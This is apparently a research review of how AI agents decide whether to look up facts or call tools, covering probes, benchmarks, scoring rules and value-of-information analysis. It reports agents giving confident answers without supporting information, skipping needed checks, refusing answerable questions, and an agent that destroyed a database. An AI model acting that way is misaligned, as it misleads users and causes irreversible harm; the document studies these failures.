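The researchers identified high-certainty errors using three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts had certainty above the cutoff. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported 10% to 40% and showed that such errors also occurred in a model with 27 billion parameters.

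An agent that looks things up only when it is uncertain would miss these errors. If it makes 100 errors on facts it could have recalled correctly, and its certainty is above the cutoff for checking in 25 of them, it could catch at most 75. Raising the cutoff could catch more, but the agent would also check more of its correct recollections.

Simhi and colleagues found evidence that at least some of the right answers were still available inside the models. They calculated the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, then added that difference to the model's activations as it answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the model had never recalled correctly. The method failed on most errors of both types, so it is more useful as evidence about their causes than as a fix.

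Probes caught more of the high-certainty errors than the other methods. On average across six models, asking a model to reconsider its answer or changing the prompt worked worst, and measures of certainty also did poorly. An ordinary probe did almost as well on these errors as on others, and training it on extra examples of them helped a little. So probes can detect some errors from the activations even when the output looks certain.

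This doesn't directly contradict the finding that probes struggle with associated errors. Simhi and colleagues selected errors on facts a model could recall in another context, while Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended heavily on the subject's name, so the two groups may overlap only partly. Models also rarely made the same mistakes, even when both knew the facts, so a list of errors from one model would poorly predict another's.

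### Signs that a question has no answer

Even if a model's activations contain a warning, the model may not act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, testing ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Each collection mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. In one, the unanswerable questions have no definite answer. In the other two, the model receives a text with each question, and the text lacks the information needed to answer the unanswerable ones.

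They measured each model's preference just before it began to write. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Some tokens typically begin a refusal, such as the first token of "Don't know", and the researchers treated all the others as beginning an answer. They defined the margin as

margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins a refusal

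A positive margin means the model's best answering token is more likely than its best refusing token. In one example, an unanswerable question gave a margin of 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as likely. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Unanswerable questions usually had lower margins than answerable ones. The AUROC for separating the two by margin averaged 0.811 across all the models and collections and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin was still on the side of answering. That share ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

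To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers attached a dial to each component and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. They call the components whose dials resisted this pressure the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which typically contained about 5% of a model's components.

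Components that favour answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the later components often fail to reverse a preference for answering that has already built up. When the researchers moderately strengthened the abstaining components, false answers fell from 30% to 20%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32% to 42%.

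However, removing the components that favour answering made the models switch from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse. It also made the margin worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components therefore both push toward an answer and help distinguish the two kinds of question.

The researchers next trained a small network on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did. Wrongful refusals fell from 32% to 12.7%. Part of this gain probably comes from a better cutoff, since the small network's cutoff was tuned on extra examples and the margin's stayed at zero. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also rose by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the separate contributions contain information that is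 lost when the model adds them together.

But an unanswerable question is different from a false memory. A model can notice that a passage leaves out a date by reading it. A question about which paper Karpathy wrote or which parameters a function takes has a correct answer, and the model may remember the wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their claims. Their study shows that models can fail to act on a warning in their activations, but not that false memories produce such a warning.

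### Which false recollections leave a trace

Inventions leave the clearest traces in a model's activations when the model hardly knows the subject. When an agent invents a paper by an obscure author, its activations often look different from those behind a true recollection. But the author's obscurity may be nearly as good a warning, and comparing repeated answers may reveal the problem without a probe.

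A model's internal states sometimes also show signs of an error when the model can recall the correct fact in another context, even if its answer seems certain. These signs are weakest for errors based on strong, real associations, such as naming the wrong city for a famous person. Outdated function names might be similar, since they would also seem familiar, but none of these experiments tested outdated facts.

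An agent could therefore treat a probe's warning as a good reason to check, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that what it remembers about a familiar subject is true. Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool, which is closer to the decision an agent faces.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old. Current frontier models may have clearer internal signals, especially if their developers have trained them to decline questions they would get wrong. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a probe needs a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for closed models.

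## Do agents check when they need to, and how is this measured?

Agents often skip lookups they need and make unnecessary ones. In a test from May 2026, four small open models skipped 57% to 74% of the factual lookups they needed. Some commercial models do much better, at least when a question is plainly about recent news. But the results depend heavily on which lookups are counted as necessary. By one reasonable measure, most of the small models did worse than an agent that never checks.

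### Deciding which lookups an agent needs

The number of lookups an agent makes is a poor measure of its judgement. An agent that looks up everything, even the capital of France, would have the highest count and would probably be accurate too, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the unnecessary lookups. If a test penalized every lookup and ignored errors, the best strategy would be never to check. A useful test therefore has to establish, for each question, whether the agent needed to look up the answer.

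Earlier tests usually had people or a strong model decide this, and they mostly used clear cases, such as today's weather. But a fact that a large model recalls reliably may be unknown to a small one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore defined need separately for each model. They had the model answer every question ten times without tools. If it got even one of the ten answers wrong, they counted the question as needing a tool. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool, asked the question again and recorded whether it made a tool call. Each question falls into one of four cells:

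| | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | Appropriate | Missed lookup |
| Tool not needed | Needless lookup | Appropriate |

The mismatch rate is the share of all questions with a missed or needless lookup. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. The mismatch rate was 26.5% to 54.0% on the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% on the factual questions.

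Ten correct answers out of ten is a strict standard. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing (0.95^10), so the test would count 40% of such questions as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of factual questions counted as needing a tool rose from 22.5% to 31.4%. How strict the standard should be depends on how much harm an error would do. Being right 95% of the time may be enough for a trivia question but not for a command that deletes a database.

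The definition also leaves out whether the tool would help. A model may need help with a question about a popular misconception, but a search could return the same misconception.

### How many needed lookups the models skipped

The mismatch rate combines two different errors. The published counts make it possible to separate them. Qwen3-8B, for example, needed a search for 215 factual questions and made one for 69 of them, so it skipped 146, or 68%. It also searched on 108 of the 602 questions that it could answer reliably by itself. These are the results for all four models on the factual questions:

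| Model | Needed lookups skipped | Needed lookups made | Unneeded lookups made | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 32.1% | 17.9% | 14.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.8% | 40.2% | 33.7% | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 43.0% | 20.7% | 22.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 8.6 points |

The last column measures how selectively each model searched. A model that searched at random would score about zero, and a perfect one 100 points. All four models searched somewhat more often when they needed to, but Qwen3-4B was only slightly better than random.

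The mismatch rate treats a missed lookup and a needless one as equally bad. Because most questions didn't need a lookup, never searching would have given all four models a lower mismatch rate on the factual questions. Qwen3-8B's rate, for example, would have fallen from 31.1% to 26.3%, with 215 missed lookups as its only errors. Never using the calculator would also have lowered the rate for three of the four models in arithmetic. For an agent about to run a command, however, a missed lookup is usually much worse than a needless one.

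The models also didn't consistently check too much or too little. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B skipped 24% of the calculator calls it needed but made 45% of the calls it didn't need. The other three models skipped 70% to 75% of the calls they needed. So an agent's record on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

### What happens when a prompt discourages checking

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool that varies the need for a tool. Its 18 simulated environments cover three kinds of need: a calculation too large to do without a calculator, a fact missing from the model's memory, and a procedure with too many steps to follow without error. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In one environment, an easy task is to say when people first landed on the Moon, and a hard one is to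 say when an invented treaty was signed.

The researchers tested six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, the models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The main results come from 2,250 tasks in 15 of the environments. The other three require chains of three dependent steps.

When given tools and no special instructions, the models made too many calls. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Llama 3.1 8B made 3,708 calls on the 2,250 tasks in this test, though it had skipped 74% of the calculator calls it needed in the test by Cheng and colleagues. The two tests used different prompts, tools and tasks, so it's unclear which of these caused the change. But how readily a model checks evidently depends on the setup as well as the model.

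Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly. The models made fewer calls and lost accuracy on both easy and hard tasks. On average, for every 100 calls avoided, they gave about 11 fewer correct answers on easy tasks and 32 fewer on hard ones. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary reduced calls by only about 6 per 100 tasks.

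Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked better on some easy tasks, but it still suppressed necessary calls. It also made the Llama models stop using tools almost completely. They wrote that they would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Moon found something similar with confidence thresholds, where small changes in wording had a much larger effect than the threshold on how often models declined to answer. A developer who adds a line about checking to an agent's instructions therefore has to test how it affects both necessary and unnecessary lookups.

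### Using a probe to decide

Prompts may fail because the model has no information about when it needs a tool, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To find out which, Sun and colleagues recorded each model's activations after it read a task but before it began to respond. They also had the model attempt each task without tools, and counted the task as needing a tool if the model failed. A probe trained on the activations from 900 tasks predicted which of the other 2,250 needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the model.

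The Probe and Prefill method uses this probe. If the probe's score is below a chosen threshold, the program starts the model's response with the sentence "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the response with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the response, but does not have to follow that sentence. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer tool calls or lower it to get more, which gives finer control than rewording a prompt.

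At a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The results varied a lot between models:

| Model | Change in tool calls | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −21% | +0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −38% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −45% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −52% | −4.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −36% | −9.8 points |
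| Llama 3.3 70B | −34% | +5.2 points |

The average loss is small partly because a large gain for one Llama model offsets a large loss for the other. Both Llama models often ignored the opening sentence, so the probe had less control over what they did.

The probe was also a better guide to when to use a tool than the model's own account of its abilities. The researchers compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, adjusting each until the model made about 76 tool calls per 100 tasks. Accuracy was 90.4% when the probe chose which tasks got a tool and 87.1% when the choice depended on asking the model whether it could solve the task alone.

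### The knowing-doing gap

Both papers conclude that models often have a signal that they need a tool but don't act on it. Cheng and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, where "knowing" means only that a probe can extract the information from the activations. The study of the Commit-Abstain Circuit found a similar gap, in which models decided to answer a question despite signs that it had no answer.

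To locate the problem, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The two directions were almost at right angles at the last word of the question in the late layers, which most directly determine what the model writes next. The researchers take this as evidence that the model's internal signal of needing a tool has little effect on whether it calls one. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, so it isn't limited to very small models.

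The angle suggests that a model ignores the signal but can't prove it, because probes with quite different directions can sometimes separate the same examples. Changing the activations and observing what the model does would be a stronger test. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction that predicts a call, they reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. They didn't run this test for the direction that predicts need, and they acknowledge that the evidence for that direction is only correlational.

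They also traced each question through two steps, from actual need to the probe's estimate of need, and from that estimate to the model's action. Most mismatches arose at the second step. However, this analysis may include questions they had trained the probe on, which would make the first step look more reliable than it is.

A separate experiment on new questions avoids this problem. The researchers forced the model to call the tool whenever the probe predicted a need and prevented a call whenever it didn't. Any mismatch that remained was therefore the probe's own error:

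| Model and task | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% |

Following the probe removed 61% to 77% of the mismatch in arithmetic but only 35% to 45% on factual questions. So in arithmetic, most of the problem does seem to come from agents not following the signal. On factual questions, an agent that followed the signal exactly would still make many of the same mistakes about what to look up.

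Asking a model whether it needs a tool isn't a reliable way to find out either. Cheng and colleagues had models answer that question with yes or no before they responded to each task. Llama 3.1 8B said no for every factual question, although it had failed at least one of its ten attempts on 228 of them. Being asked also changed what the models did next. Depending on the model, 21% to 35% of decisions about whether to search for facts differed from those made without being asked. A test that asks an agent whether it needs to check may therefore not measure how the agent normally behaves.

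### Why the signal is weaker for facts

Sun and colleagues report a strong signal in all six of their models, while Cheng and colleagues find it strong for arithmetic but weaker for factual questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, their probes reached a moderate score at 86% of the tested positions for arithmetic but only 40% for factual questions.

Part of the explanation is probably that difficulty is easier to see in some tasks than in others. A long sum or a product of two huge numbers looks hard, and a probe can detect that without any information about what the model can do. Cheng and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a factual question is much harder to judge from its wording. The factual tasks in When2Tool are easier to tell apart because the easy ones are about famous things and most of the hard ones are about fictional things. Earlier experiments found that known and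 unknown names can be distinguished well from a model's activations, so these tasks are close to the best case for a probe. A wrong belief about a familiar library would be much harder to detect.

Sun and colleagues tested whether difficulty alone could explain their results. They trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures. At one threshold, this probe led to 82.2% accuracy with 47 calls per 100 tasks, compared with 84.8% and 46 calls for the original. Training on the model's own successes and failures seems to help, though the original probe also had more training examples. The researchers say the comparison doesn't rule out that the original probe relies on surface signs of difficulty.

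The researchers also tried the method with Qwen3-4B on six existing sets of factual questions, which were not written to be obviously easy or impossible. Probes trained on each set had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, well below the 0.95 reached with the same model on When2Tool. On HotpotQA, which requires combining two facts, the best setting halved the number of searches and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, it saved only 6% of searches and lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 42.0%. The researchers chose these settings by their results on the test questions, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

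Engineered difficulty therefore seems to account for much of the disagreement, but the papers also measured need differently, one with a single attempt without tools and the other with ten. They also scored their probes on different scales. Nobody has yet applied both definitions of need to the same questions.

### Evidence from commercial models

Studies of commercial models usually can't examine activations, but they can record when the models search. FACTS Search, a benchmark from Google, gives every model the same search engine. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, used it to test 15 models on 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts. These are some of the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two:

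| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.28 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 3.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 3.34 |

More searching was not associated with better answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 made almost the same number of searches, but GPT-5.1 gave twice as many wrong answers. What a model searches for and how it uses the results evidently matter too.

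FACTS Search can't show whether these models search selectively. Its developers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so there are few opportunities for a needless search. They based this filter on only one model, and a stronger model may already know some of the remaining answers. An average of 3.4 searches could also include ten searches on some questions and none on others.

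Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether five commercial models, each with its own company's search tool, searched when they needed to and avoided unnecessary searches. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training. Every question included an option to say that there wasn't enough information.

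GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Mistral Small didn't search on 152 of 191 news questions. On 90 of those 152, it chose the option for having too little information, even though it could have searched. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. This looks like a knowing-doing gap in a commercial product, but the prompt may have contributed, because it told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a programming error, so the comparison between the two isn't fair.

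The wording of the questions also made the task easier. About 58% of the news questions contained a time clue, such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the 200 familiar questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model on the news questions by taking the share on which it searched and answered correctly, then subtracting the share on which it failed to act on a gap in its knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. When an agent misremembers a package name or a command, there is usually no such clue.

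The researchers couldn't reliably tell when the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had searched. All five models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about more recent models, although it tests whether they notice missing information rather than whether they look it up. It gave models long records of an agent's work in a Linux terminal and asked questions about them. GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.9% of questions about something the record showed directly. When the record didn't contain the answer, GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer anyway 23.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 39.4% of the time. More reasoning didn't reliably help GPT-5.5 with these questions. It did best with high reasoning effort, but low, medium and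 very high effort all gave worse results than none.

The models couldn't run any commands in this test. In real use, an agent could often find the information by listing a directory or opening a file. But it would need a reason to look, and in about a quarter of these cases GPT-5.5 answered as if it already had the information.

Models can also trust a lookup too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) used 90 questions to measure how often search results overrode an answer that a model had got right without tools. The rate was 33% to 40% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The margins of error are wide, but the result suggests that an extra search is not always an improvement.

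### Charging for wrong actions

Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting points for wrong answers, so that guessing no longer pays. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, do the same for function calls, another name for tool calls. Their score is

(correct calls − incorrect calls) / all cases

An abstention counts as neither correct nor incorrect. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and gets 70 right, for a score of (70 − 30)/100 = 0.40. If it instead withheld 20 of the wrong calls and 5 of the right ones, it would score (65 − 10)/100 = 0.55 but complete fewer tasks.

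Broecker and colleagues used this score to evaluate a filter for three small open models. Each model writes the same call several times, and a classifier uses the differences between the versions to decide whether to let the call through. On one collection of function calls, the filter raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.342 to 0.453 when it used only the text of the calls. Adding token probabilities raised the score to 0.532, and also adding activations raised it only to 0.541. Li, Ma and Wang had also found that activations can add little once a classifier has the text, the probabilities and repeated answers.

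The score deducts one point for a wrong call, so acting is worthwhile whenever the agent's confidence is above 50%. That threshold is far too low for deleting a database, but developers can raise it by increasing the penalty. A 99-point penalty would set the threshold at 99%.

This score still doesn't penalize lookups, so an agent that checked every call could reach the maximum, however long it took. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which found that web search raised the accuracy of five frontier models by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, suggests also reporting the accuracy gained per search. That would expose wasteful searching, but it could reward an agent that checks too little. An agent that makes one search and corrects one error gains one correct answer per search, while an agent that makes 30 searches and corrects 27 errors gains only 0.9, even though the second agent is far more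 useful.

### Checking saved notes

The right way to check a saved note may be to ask the user. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) presents a benchmark called the Memory-Clarification Boundary. In each scenario, a model has information from an earlier conversation that it might use in a new situation. It can save the information permanently, use it only for now, verify it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, if a note says that a restaurant is open tonight and the user wants to rely on it next month, the model should verify it. If the user says "Make it like last time" and several earlier documents fit, the model should ask.

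The main test has 70 scenarios, and 18 of them call for verification. The researchers ran it in two ways. In one, the model named the right action. In the other, it chose a tool, such as one for checking a source or one for writing to memory. This is how often each model chose verification when it was the right action:

| Model | Naming the action | Choosing a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
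| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

This resembles the knowing-doing gap, since the models recognised the right action more often than they selected the tool for it. But the two prompts also described the task differently, and Li and colleagues warn that the change of format may not be the cause. The tools did nothing when the models chose them, so the test doesn't show whether checking would have improved results.

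Even the high scores for naming the action need a second figure, which is the share of notes a model chose to verify that needed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 17 of the 18 notes that needed verification, but fewer than half of the notes it chose to verify needed it. A model that chose to verify all 70 notes would find all 18, but would be right about only those 18.

Always saving the information, one of several simple rules tested for comparison, was right in 25.7% of the scenarios. A rule that chose the most common correct action for each scenario's category was right in 80.0%, close to the 81.4% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved with a basic prompt. The model couldn't see the categories, but the result suggests that recognising the type of scenario is enough to choose the right action most of the time.

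### What a sound test would include

A sound test would first have the agent attempt the task repeatedly without tools to establish whether it needs to check, as Cheng and colleagues did. It would then observe the agent doing the task normally, without asking beforehand whether it needed to check. True and false recollections would look alike, so that the agent couldn't pass by checking whenever it saw a year, a huge number or an obviously unfamiliar name. Some false recollections should concern familiar things, such as a function that a popular library has since renamed. Some lookups should also fail or return wrong information, as they do in real use.

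For each item, the test would record whether the agent checked and what it did afterwards. It could then report the shares of needed and unneeded checks that the agent made, and the number of wrong actions. Combining these into one score requires stating the penalty for a wrong action and for a check, and comparing the agent with one that never checks and one that always does.

Suppose an agent is about to take 100 actions, of which 20 depend on false recollections and 80 on true ones. Each correct action earns 1 point, and each check subtracts 0.2 points. Assume that checking a false recollection always reveals the error and lets the agent correct it. The selective agent checks 15 of the false recollections and 10 of the true ones.

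| Agent | Checks | Wrong actions | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0 | 20 | 60 | −100 |
| Always checks | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Checks selectively | 25 | 5 | 85 | 45 |

When the penalty for an error is 1 point, the selective agent does best. When the penalty is 9 points, the selective agent loses more points on the five false recollections it missed than it saves by making fewer checks, and the agent that always checks does better. The selective agent made the same decisions in both cases, so a test of whether an agent checks well enough must specify the penalty for errors.

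## When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making when its result could change what the agent does and the loss it prevents outweighs, on average, the time and resources it uses. The agent therefore has to consider how likely the memory is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how reliable the check is, and what would be lost by not acting at all.

### One address, two parcels

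*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent with a shipping address in memory. The user supplied the address sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. The agent should send routine printed documents without confirming the address, because checking would be more trouble than the occasional lost envelope. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it shouldn't send the parcel.

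The address, its age, its source and the confidence in it are the same in both cases. A score based on the memory alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to check, however accurate the score is.

The agent also needs to know which of its memories the action depends on. A search of its notes might return the customer's address, phone number and past orders, but only a wrong address would send the parcel to the wrong place. Wang and colleagues call a memory critical if an error in it would materially change the loss from the action, so whether a memory is critical depends on the action.

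### What information is worth

The value of information is the most that a decision maker should pay to learn something before deciding. Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966. Information has value only if it might change the decision, so a check is worth nothing to an agent that would send a parcel whatever the result.

Suppose that 10% of remembered addresses are wrong. A check costs $1 and gives the right result 95% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Declining to send a parcel costs $10 in delay and inconvenience. For 1,000 parcels, the checks would come out as follows:

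| | Check confirms the address | Check rejects the address |
|---|---|---|
| Address is right (900) | 855 | 45 |
| Address is wrong (100) | 5 | 95 |

Suppose each misdirected parcel costs $500. If the agent sends all 1,000 without checking, 100 go to the wrong address, for an average loss of $50 per parcel. If it checks every address but ignores the results, 100 still go to the wrong address, and it has also paid for the checks.

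The check helps only if the agent declines the 140 parcels whose addresses fail it. Then 5 parcels go astray, which costs $2.50 per parcel when averaged over all parcels. Declining the 140 adds $1.40 and the check adds $1, for a total of $4.90. Without the check, the agent's best option is to decline every parcel, at $10 each. The check therefore saves $6.10 per parcel before its own cost and $5.10 after it.

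An agent can't decide when to check by scoring each check on how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the planned action. Wang and colleagues show that this score can never be positive, so an agent that checked only when it was positive would never check. A confirmation lowers the estimated risk and a rejection raises it, and on average the two cancel out exactly.

### When to go ahead, check or decline

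The same numbers show how the best decision changes with the harm from a mistake. Let H be the cost of sending a parcel to the wrong address. The average cost per parcel of each choice is

go ahead: 0.1 × H

check and follow the result: 1 + 0.14 × 10 + 0.005 × H = 2.4 + 0.005 × H

decline: 10

The 0.14 is the share of addresses that the check rejects, and the 0.005 is the share that it wrongly confirms.

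Going ahead without checking costs the same as checking when 0.1 × H = 2.4 + 0.005 × H, which makes H, the cost of a mistake, about $25. Checking costs the same as declining when 2.4 + 0.005 × H = 10, which makes H $1,520. The agent should go ahead without checking when a mistake costs less than about $25, check when it costs between $25 and $1,520, and decline without checking when it costs more.

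| Cost of a mistake | Go ahead | Check and follow the result | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.00 | $2.45 | $10 | Go ahead |
| $50 | $5.00 | $2.65 | $10 | Check |
| $1,000 | $100 | $7.40 | $10 | Check |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $52.40 | $10 | Decline |

If a mistake costs less than about $15, the check can't change a sensible decision. About 68% of the addresses it rejects (95 of 140) are wrong, so if a mistake costs $10, sending the parcel to a rejected address costs about $6.80 on average, which is less than declining. For mistakes that cost between $15 and $25, a rejection would change the decision, but the check would save less than the $1 it costs.

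The upper limit exists because the check sometimes confirms a wrong address. Of the 860 addresses it confirms, 5 (about 0.6%) are wrong. If a mistake costs $10,000, sending a parcel to a confirmed address still costs about $58 on average, so the agent should decline even after a confirmation. Since it would decline either way, the check wastes $1. Increasing the check's reliability from 95% to 99% would raise the upper limit from $1,520 to $7,920.

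Using a perfect check is cheaper than declining, however large H is. The check rejects exactly the 100 wrong addresses, so the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = $2, compared with $10 for declining. But if the perfect check cost $9 or more, declining would be at least as good when a mistake is very expensive.

Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any single check that is better than chance, although the range in which checking is best can shrink to nothing if the check takes too many resources. An agent must therefore be able to decline before making any checks. If the PocketOS agent had declined, a person would have had to solve the credential problem, a minor inconvenience compared with losing the database.

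Two checks can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. Suppose an action depends on two independent claims, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. A mistake costs $100, declining costs $10, and a perfect check of either claim costs $1. If the agent checks only one claim and finds it true, acting still has an expected loss of $30, so it should decline. A single check therefore never changes the decision. If the agent instead checks the second claim whenever the first is true, it pays an average of $1.70 for checks. It declines 51% of the time, which adds an average of $5.10. The total is $6.80, compared with $10 for declining without checking.

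### Can a model do this calculation itself?

Language models can apply such a rule in simple games. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The player can guess which box it is or look inside one first, and each look multiplies the final reward by a fixed factor, such as 0.9. The best strategy is to guess once the chance of being right is above that factor. Even small models could reason about this trade-off, but models struggled to do so without help on more realistic tasks.

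Explaining the costs in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept querying sources they had judged useless. When the researchers told a model that it could answer without evidence, it often stopped too early. On 55% of the questions whose source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before it had any real result. Agents given a budget of steps worked until it ran out. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth step to the sixteenth but didn't make them more successful. Stating the stopping rule helped only partly.

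A separate program can do the calculation instead, much as Moon used one to apply confidence thresholds. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that can ask the user a question before acting. The method weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the burden on the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best confidence thresholds hand-tuned for each task.

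### A test of AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues built a similar program, AMV-Guard, for checking stored memories. When an agent proposes an action that would change something, AMV-Guard lists the claims the action depends on and estimates the chance that each is wrong. It then calculates the value of each available check, runs the most valuable one, updates its estimates and repeats. When no remaining check is worth running, it either allows the action or declines it. If the checks show that a claim is almost certainly false, it sends the action back to the agent, which can propose another. Under a fixed safety limit, it never allows an action with an estimated chance of serious harm above 5%.

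The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents do tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. An agent first saved facts to memory, and in most scenarios the researchers then secretly changed some of them. In some scenarios, they also made the checks unreliable, contradictory or unavailable. AMV-Guard and the other policies then judged the first action that the agent proposed from memory. The test had 600 such actions, and the researchers ran each one three times:

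| Policy | Harmful approvals | Average cost of checks | Cases with an approved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Always verify | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44.17% of cases, largely because only a third of the agent's first proposals were safe. It approved all of those. The other approvals were for actions the agent proposed after a rejection. In another 31.83% of cases, the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24% AMV-Guard declined.

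The policy of always verifying still allowed harm because of how it used the results. It made as many checks as its budget allowed, starting with those that used the least of it. It declined to act if nothing could check a needed claim, but otherwise it went ahead without calculating whether the results made the action safe enough. Some checks in the test were right only 70% of the time, so they would confirm three in ten false claims. The 23.67% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from an agent that checks everything and interprets the results carefully.

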